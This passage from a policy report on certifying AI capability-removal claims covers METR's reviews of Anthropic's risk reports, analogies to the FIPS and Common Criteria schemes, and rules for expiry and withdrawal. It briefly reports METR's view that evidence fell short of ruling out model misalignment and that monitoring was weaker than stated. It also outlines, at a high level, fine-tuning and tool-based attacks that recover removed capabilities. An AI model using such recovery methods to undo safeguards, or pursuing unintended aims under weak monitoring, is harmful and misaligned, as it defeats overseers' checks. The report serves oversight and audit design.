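Disclosure has improved at some of these companies since then. Anthropic now publishes cyber scores with and without safeguards, as it did for Opus 4.8, and OpenAI published results for a gpt-oss model it had deliberately attacked. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed risks from AI agents inside the companies. These examples don't show whether the rest of the industry has improved.

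An auditor checking a removal claim would need more than the two scores Bowen and colleagues ask for. Anthropic measured both of Opus 4.7's CyberGym scores after its experiment with reducing cyber skills, so the auditor would also need to know how an otherwise identical model, trained without that experiment, scores with safeguards off.

### When a reviewer sees more than the public

Companies will not publish everything, so an outside reviewer sometimes has to judge evidence on the public's behalf. METR did this with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company released in redacted form in August. The report's section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, breaks the argument into eight numbered claims, so a reviewer can dispute one without rejecting the rest.

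In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), after reading the internal version of that section. The reviewers tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They thought the evidence fell well short of ruling out misalignment. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than even a careful reader of that version would have concluded.

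The terms of this review were poor. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the report and called their review relatively lightweight, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, which is reassuring about this review. But a veto still weakens reviews in general, because the public may never hear about those a company blocks.

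METR got better terms for its next review, which covered the use of AI to speed up AI research. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the wider assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

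Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic publicly described AI as making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence may well be true, but it suggests that the speedup was further below 2 than Anthropic estimated. A removal claim could mislead in the same way if a developer described a score of 37.9 only as "below the 38-point limit". Publishing the score and its margin of error would prevent this.

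A private review can also lead a company to change its report. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report with access to non-public material and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research. In May, METR (2026) published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that METR has gained nearly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as an employee. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, that METR has too few staff, and that the two organizations have close social ties. The objection about revocation is the easiest to address in an audit of a removal claim, because the contract can fix the auditor's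 access before testing begins and require both sides to announce if that access ends early.

### Keeping hazardous material out of the public file

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra worries that talk of outside verification is premature, because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it relies on opaque judgment. This is a strong argument for publishing the audit file, since outside researchers may notice a badly chosen control or a weak attack that the auditor missed.

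Some of the records an auditor needs would also help an attacker directly. A list of the documents that a developer's filter removed would give an attacker a ready-made collection for retraining the model, and the filter itself could help someone find more. Detailed settings for a successful recovery attack would save an attacker the work of finding them, and the test tasks might contain hazardous information. Publishing the tasks would also make them unreliable for later tests, because developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident.

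Most other items are fairly safe to publish: the hashes, the number of documents removed, the filter's error rates, the attack budget, the kinds of attack, the scores and the collateral damage. Bowen and colleagues suggest a similar division, in which companies would at least publish whether a model crossed a stated threshold, and would give government bodies such as AI security institutes the detailed methods and results that they can't safely publish. Companies would also give those institutes access to models without safeguards, under strict security.

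The public can still get some evidence about a secret test. Like WMDP's developers, an auditor could release a harmless set of tasks and the scores on both the harmless and the secret ones. The auditor could also publish a hash of the secret tasks before testing starts, so that a government reviewer could later confirm that nobody had swapped out the difficult ones. A second team could repeat part of the test without relying on the first team's account.

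Secrecy also gives a developer an excuse to hide results that are merely embarrassing. METR set a useful precedent in its *Frontier Risk Report* by stating that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. For removal claims, the developer should also have to say whether each redaction covers material that could help an attacker or a commercial secret. The auditor should be free to disagree in public. A developer might reasonably withhold a list of virology papers because it could help an attacker, but would struggle to give that reason for withholding the number of papers its filter missed.

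## Issuing, maintaining and withdrawing a certificate

An audit describes a model on the day of the test. Someone who relies on the result a year later also needs to know whether anyone has since disproved the claim, and who would have announced it. A certification scheme adds an organization that decides who may test, issues a public certificate with an expiry date, and can withdraw it.

### Three existing schemes

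Under Common Criteria, national certification bodies license private laboratories. A developer picks a laboratory, pays it and hands over the product. The laboratory writes a report, which the national body reviews before issuing a certificate.

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that does a product's encryption. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly validate modules against it. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025), the vendor chooses an accredited laboratory to test the module, and the two agencies review the laboratory's report. NIST's accreditation program, NVLAP, accredits the laboratories and covers its costs from the fees they pay, according to NIST's *NVLAP Fee Structure*.

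NAID AAA is a certification for companies that shred documents or wipe drives for other organizations. Their trade association, i-SIGMA, sets the rules in its *Certification Specifications Reference Manual* (2026), and only i-SIGMA members can apply.

| | Common Criteria | FIPS 140 | NAID AAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A licensed private laboratory | A laboratory accredited by NVLAP | An outside auditor |
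| Who decides | The national certification body | NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | i-SIGMA's staff, with its board deciding on removals |
| Who pays | The developer | The vendor pays the laboratory, and NIST charges the laboratory $16,000–19,000 for a full review | The certified firm |
| What they examine | A stated version of a product, within a stated scope | A stated version of a module, within a boundary the vendor draws | Staff, premises, procedures and a few wiped drives |
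| How long it lasts | Varies by country | Five years, or two for an interim validation | One year, with a scheduled audit every second year |
| How it ends | Expiry or withdrawal | "Historical" or "revoked" status | Expiry, suspension or removal |

Common Criteria certificates vary widely in how long they last. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* lists a five-year Japanese certificate for an office printer, and sec-certs also lists a two-year US certificate for network switches.

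The FIPS program has unusual force because federal agencies have to buy from its list. In *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, NIST tells them to treat data protected by unvalidated encryption as if it were plain text. A government could likewise treat any model without a removal certificate as having the capability. Developers would then have a reason to get their models tested even if testing were voluntary.

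NAID AAA has the most direct test of the three. The auditor gives a drive-wiping firm two drives that hold known data, and the firm wipes and returns them before the auditor leaves. The auditor also picks two drives at random from those the firm has already wiped for customers. A data recovery service then tries to read all four, and the firm fails if the service finds data on any of them.

The two planted drives show that the firm can wipe a drive when it knows someone is checking. Only the two random drives show how well it normally wipes them, and two is a small sample. If a firm left data on 5% of its drives, both random drives would be clean about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). The recovery service also looks only for data that is "conventionally retrievable", so a pass gives little information about whether a well-equipped laboratory could recover data from the drives.

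i-SIGMA adds unannounced audits, which can come at any time. A firm that refuses one may have to pay a fine equal to its application fee and face another surprise visit within three months. But the manual requires firms to let the auditor in only if this is "not a hardship", which sounds like a generous exception. A suspended firm may also continue to operate as a certified member, with "Temporarily Suspended" next to its name on i-SIGMA's website, until it fixes the problem or loses the certificate.

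### The encrypted drives that opened without a password

In December 2009, the German security firm SySS published a method for breaking into several encrypted USB drives. IEEE Spectrum reported that an attacker could reconstruct the data within seconds, whatever the password.

The drives' encryption was sound. Nextgov's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010) reports that they used AES with a 256-bit key. The weakness was in the program that checked the password on the owner's computer. When the password was correct, the program always sent the drive the same string of characters to authorize decryption. SySS wrote a tool that made the program send that string whatever password was entered. *CVE-2010-0227*, the entry for Verbatim's drives in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, attributes the flaw to checking passwords on the computer instead of in the drive's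 hardware.

At least three of the affected models had FIPS 140-2 validation. NIST said that, based on its initial analysis, the flaw appeared to be in the software that authorized decryption, not in the module it had certified. It began reviewing its process but had not revoked the certificates when Nextgov reported the story in January 2010. NIST was probably right, but that did not help anyone who had lost a drive, because buyers needed the whole drive to keep its contents secret and the laboratory had tested only one part of it.

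A second scheme, the Australasian Information Security Evaluation Program, had recently examined the same product line. Its *Certification Report* on SanDisk's Cruzer Enterprise FIPS Edition is dated 28 September 2009, less than three months before the SySS paper. According to the report, the physical scope of the evaluation included only the drive's circuit board. The second certificate added little assurance against the flaw, which was on the computer, because both evaluations concentrated on the device.

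Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* reports that Kingston recalled three ranges of drives, while Verbatim and SanDisk issued software updates. An update can protect a drive its owner still has, but is unlikely to help if the drive has already been stolen.

Schneier on Security's *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked* (2010) blames the way people read the certificate: "This crypto thingy is certified, so it must be secure." NIST publishes the limits of its certificates, though few buyers are likely to read them. *Validated Modules* explains that certificates cover modules, which may be only one component of a product, and that NIST has not verified the vendors' descriptions of the modules.

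### The flaw in certified chips

The 2017 failure was inside the chip, in a software library from the chip maker Infineon that generated RSA keys. RSA encryption relies on two large secret prime numbers, which the owner multiplies together to get part of a public key. Anyone can see the product, but finding the two primes from it should take too long to be practical. Infineon's library generated primes with a particular structure, so an attacker had far fewer possibilities to search and needed only the public key to start.

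Czech researchers found the flaw and called the attack ROCA. Their page, CRoCS's *ROCA*, states that the flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified under FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria. The Common Criteria devices were certified at EAL 5+, a higher level than most commercial products aim for.

Bernstein and Lange (2017) report in *Reconstructing ROCA* that the attack takes less than three months on one processor core for a 1024-bit key and less than 100 years for a 2048-bit key, with about half as much on average. A hundred years on one core is about five weeks on a thousand cores. If a core rents for five cents an hour, that comes to roughly $44,000, close to the $50,000 attack on the invented model Heron.

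*ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), from the security company RSA, argues that laboratories missed the ROCA flaw for five years because they were never asked to look for it. In its account, the certificate covered whether the chip carried out a function securely, not whether the function itself was secure, so the evaluation never covered the fast method of generating primes. A removal certificate could easily repeat this mistake if it covered verification but not validation.

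The response took most of a year. According to Entrust (2017), the researchers told Infineon in the first week of February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before going public. By then, device makers had updates ready for many computers, but smartcards had to be physically replaced. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) reported in November that officials had so far found no evidence of identity theft.

The researchers announced the flaw on 16 October and held back the details of the attack until a conference about two weeks later. The delay gave less protection than it might seem, because Bernstein and Lange rebuilt the attack from the limited announcement. They describe their work as a case study of how quickly someone can do this.

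### Who draws the boundary and who pays

In the FIPS program, the vendor defines the boundary of the module. The vendor knows the product, but this arrangement lets it leave the risky part outside. The same problem can arise with a language model. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained did badly on hazardous biology unless the prompt included a relevant abstract. If a company sells such a model with a web search tool, a certificate for the weights alone would not cover the easiest way to recover the capability, much as the USB certificates did not. The certifier should therefore draw the boundary around everything the user gets, plus any stored weights or modules that could undo the removal.

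Nothing in the accounts of either failure shows that a laboratory was lenient with a client, though vendor payment is an obvious possible cause of both. The FIPS rules guard against the crudest conflicts of interest. A laboratory can't test a module it helped design or build, and can't own any part of the vendor. If NIST and its Canadian partner find a flaw later, they may report the laboratory to its accreditor.

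Other rules are less reassuring. When a module falls short, the laboratory may work with the vendor to fix it before submitting anything, so a buyer sees only the eventual pass, not the earlier failures. If an outsider complains about a validated module, NIST and its partner send the complaint to the laboratory that tested it and then review that laboratory's opinion. The laboratory knows the module best, but it has to assess whether its own testing was wrong.

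Payment probably matters more in certifying removal claims than in certifying encryption. A FIPS laboratory tests against a long list of fixed requirements, and a reviewer can see whether it skipped one. A laboratory that attacks a model has to decide how hard to try. It can choose unimaginative attacks, stop early and still accurately report 300 failed attempts. A developer free to choose its laboratory would soon learn which laboratories' attacks rarely succeed.

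The simplest remedy is for developers to pay the certifier, which then assigns the laboratory. The certifier could also pay a bonus for recovering the removed capability. This would ordinarily be a dangerous incentive, but a second team can check the result by rerunning the attack.

### What the law asks for in December 2026

The three sets of rules that come closest to governing removal claims do not specify what a developer must show before claiming to have removed a capability.

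Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines since August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its safety chapter calls for signatories to use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer has looked for an evaluator and can't find one.

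The code's examples of safety measures include data filtering and training a model to refuse. It also calls for such measures to be robust enough under pressure, such as from fine-tuning attacks, given how the developer releases the model. This is the closest any of the three comes to a recovery test, but it does not specify the reference model, the attack budget or the score that would count as failure. The Act's fines for misleading information concern what a developer tells the Commission, so they would not directly cover a claim in a product announcement.

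California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has stronger rules on public statements. It forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though they don't have to use any. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

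A false claim to have removed a model's ability to help with biological weapons would plausibly fall under that ban. But the law exempts developers' statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A company that ran an unlearning method, saw the scores fall and never tried to recover the ability by attacking the weights might well qualify, because no accepted standard requires more.

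New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027, with amendments that bring it close to California's law. It adds an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, including false statements.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The same concern applies to certificates, because Anthropic can more easily afford a test costing hundreds of thousands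 of dollars than a university can.

OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. A removal claim would fit well into a safety case as a premise, with the recovery tests as evidence. The format makes weak premises easier to find, but someone outside the company still has to look for them.

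### Who could certify a model

The FIPS arrangement seems the most promising of the three to copy, because it separates the people who run the tests from those who set the requirements and issue the certificate. A government AI security institute could take NIST's role. It could hold hazardous test questions that a private certifier shouldn't, and it wouldn't need to please customers. It would still answer to ministers, who may want a national AI company to do well.

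Private and non-profit laboratories could do the testing. METR and SecureBio have relevant experience, but few organizations have people who can both retrain a large model and judge an answer about virology. An accreditor would need a way to tell which laboratories are competent. The FIPS program evaluates its laboratories with a proficiency exam, an on-site assessment and tests on sample artifacts.

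The accreditor could adapt the planted drives for models by giving a laboratory several small models, some with a harmless skill hidden in their weights and others that had never learned it, without saying which were which. A laboratory that couldn't recover the hidden skill shouldn't certify that other models lack a skill. These exercises would also give the certifier a record of how often each laboratory misses a hidden skill.

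A trade association like i-SIGMA would be a poor certifier, because the people most at risk from a false removal claim are mostly not its members' customers.

Speed is a harder problem. NIST may drop a module that hasn't completed validation within two years of entering review. Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 after six weeks and released Opus 5 that July. A removal certificate that took even six months to issue would often describe a model the company no longer promoted. Certificates for open-weight models would remain useful, though, because people keep running old copies.

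### When to reopen a certificate

A certificate needs an end date even if nothing appears to have gone wrong. NIST's *2016-2014 Notices* announced a five-year limit for FIPS validations from February 2017. NIST listed 771 active certificates in late November 2026, down from the more than 1,000 it had reported earlier. Much of the drop probably came from certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 standard, which were due to leave the active list that September.

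Five years would be far too long for a model's certificate to last. If the cost of attacks fell as fast as Righetti and colleagues estimated for training AlphaFold 2, a $50,000 attack would cost about $27,000 after one year and $2,500 after five. One year seems about right, with the cost of the attack estimated again at each renewal.

Other events should reopen a certificate before it expires:

| Event | Closest existing rule | What the certifier should do |
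|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a new kind of attack | NIST and its partner investigate a flaw, then revoke, add a warning or do nothing | Run the attack on every certified model that used the same removal method |
| The developer changes the weights | Any change outside the revalidation process invalidates a FIPS module | Treat the new file as uncertified until someone tests it |
| A certified model becomes the base for another | A FIPS module becomes historical when a module it depends on does | Reopen both certificates if the base model fails |
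| The developer plans to release the weights of a hosted model | A NAID AAA firm that moves has six months to pass a new audit | Require the new test before release |
| Someone finds false or missing records | False information is a ground for revoking a FIPS validation | Revoke, and recheck the developer's other certificates |

The six months that i-SIGMA allows after a move would be too long for open weights, because thousands of people could download the file on the first day.

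Retesting has to be cheap enough that developers don't avoid it. NIST charges $2,500 to review an update that fixes a known vulnerability, compared with at least $16,000 for a full submission. A similar fast route would suit small changes to a model, but the laboratory would still need to rerun the strongest earlier attack, because the experiments with rounding suggest that small changes to weights can matter a lot.

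The certifier should also keep a list of which removal method each model used, so that when someone breaks a method, the certifier knows which models to recheck. One Infineon library put the same flaw into products from many companies, and one popular unlearning method could put the same flaw into many models.

A standard should distinguish a certificate that is merely old from one that has failed, as NIST does. Agencies can keep using a "historical" module in existing systems if they accept the risk, but they can't use a "revoked" one. For a model, "historical" would mean that nobody had repeated the tests recently, and "revoked" would mean that testers had recovered the capability within the stated budget or found that the developer had misled them.

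### Withdrawing a certificate for open weights

A developer can fix or switch off a hosted model that loses its certificate. After the ROCA vulnerability, card issuers could replace the cards because they knew who held them. Nobody has a list of everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, and people who would misuse it are less likely than others to delete it when asked.

If a certificate were withdrawn, hosting sites could take down the model file, cloud companies could stop offering the model, and businesses could switch to another. These steps would make the model less convenient to get and use, but would do almost nothing about copies on private machines.

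Announcing a withdrawal also carries a risk, because attackers who read that testers restored a named model's virology capabilities for under $50,000 will learn that the attack is worth trying. After ROCA, experts needed only a partial description to rebuild the attack. For a hosted model, the certifier could reasonably delay the announcement until the developer has fixed the problem, as the Czech researchers waited for Infineon. There may be no fix to wait for when a model's weights are open, so the certifier should probably withhold the method but announce the withdrawal soon to let hosting sites and businesses act on it.

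Most of the protection for open weights therefore has to come before release. The developer could run the model as a service for some months while vetted laboratories attack the weights under contract. This would catch some of the attacks that researchers would otherwise publish a few weeks after release, though not attacks developed in 2029.

### Whether to start now

There is a good case that certification is premature. The two best studies of document filtering for language models disagree widely on how much harder it makes recovery. Nobody has published a full recovery test, with a proper reference model, on a model as large as the largest current ones. Cotra's worry that companies rarely make claims structured enough to verify applies here. An early standard can also stay in use after it has stopped being useful, as the DoD wipe did.

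One reason to start issuing certificates now is that developers already claim to have removed capabilities from their models. A court might have to decide whether such a claim was misleading under California's law, and it would have no agreed test to use. Laboratories also won't learn to verify these claims well until someone gives them models and pays them for the work. The two-year interim validations that NIST introduced to the FIPS program in 2024 to work through a backlog are a modest precedent for a provisional scheme.

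A certifier could begin by certifying the test rather than the removal. The certificate would give the budget, date and scores, as a Weights-tested claim does, but it would have no pass mark or logo and would expire after a year. The certifier would publish bad results on the same terms as good ones, so developers would have to agree to publication before the tests began.

This would answer most of the objection about immature methods, because a measured result stays true even if a better attack appears later. People could still read any certificate as a seal of safety, as buyers of the USB drives did. For a hosted model, that mistake can usually be corrected, so a provisional certificate could reasonably help a company decide whom to serve. For open weights, a government should not treat one as enough to justify release until laboratories have a record of finding hidden capabilities planted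 to test them.
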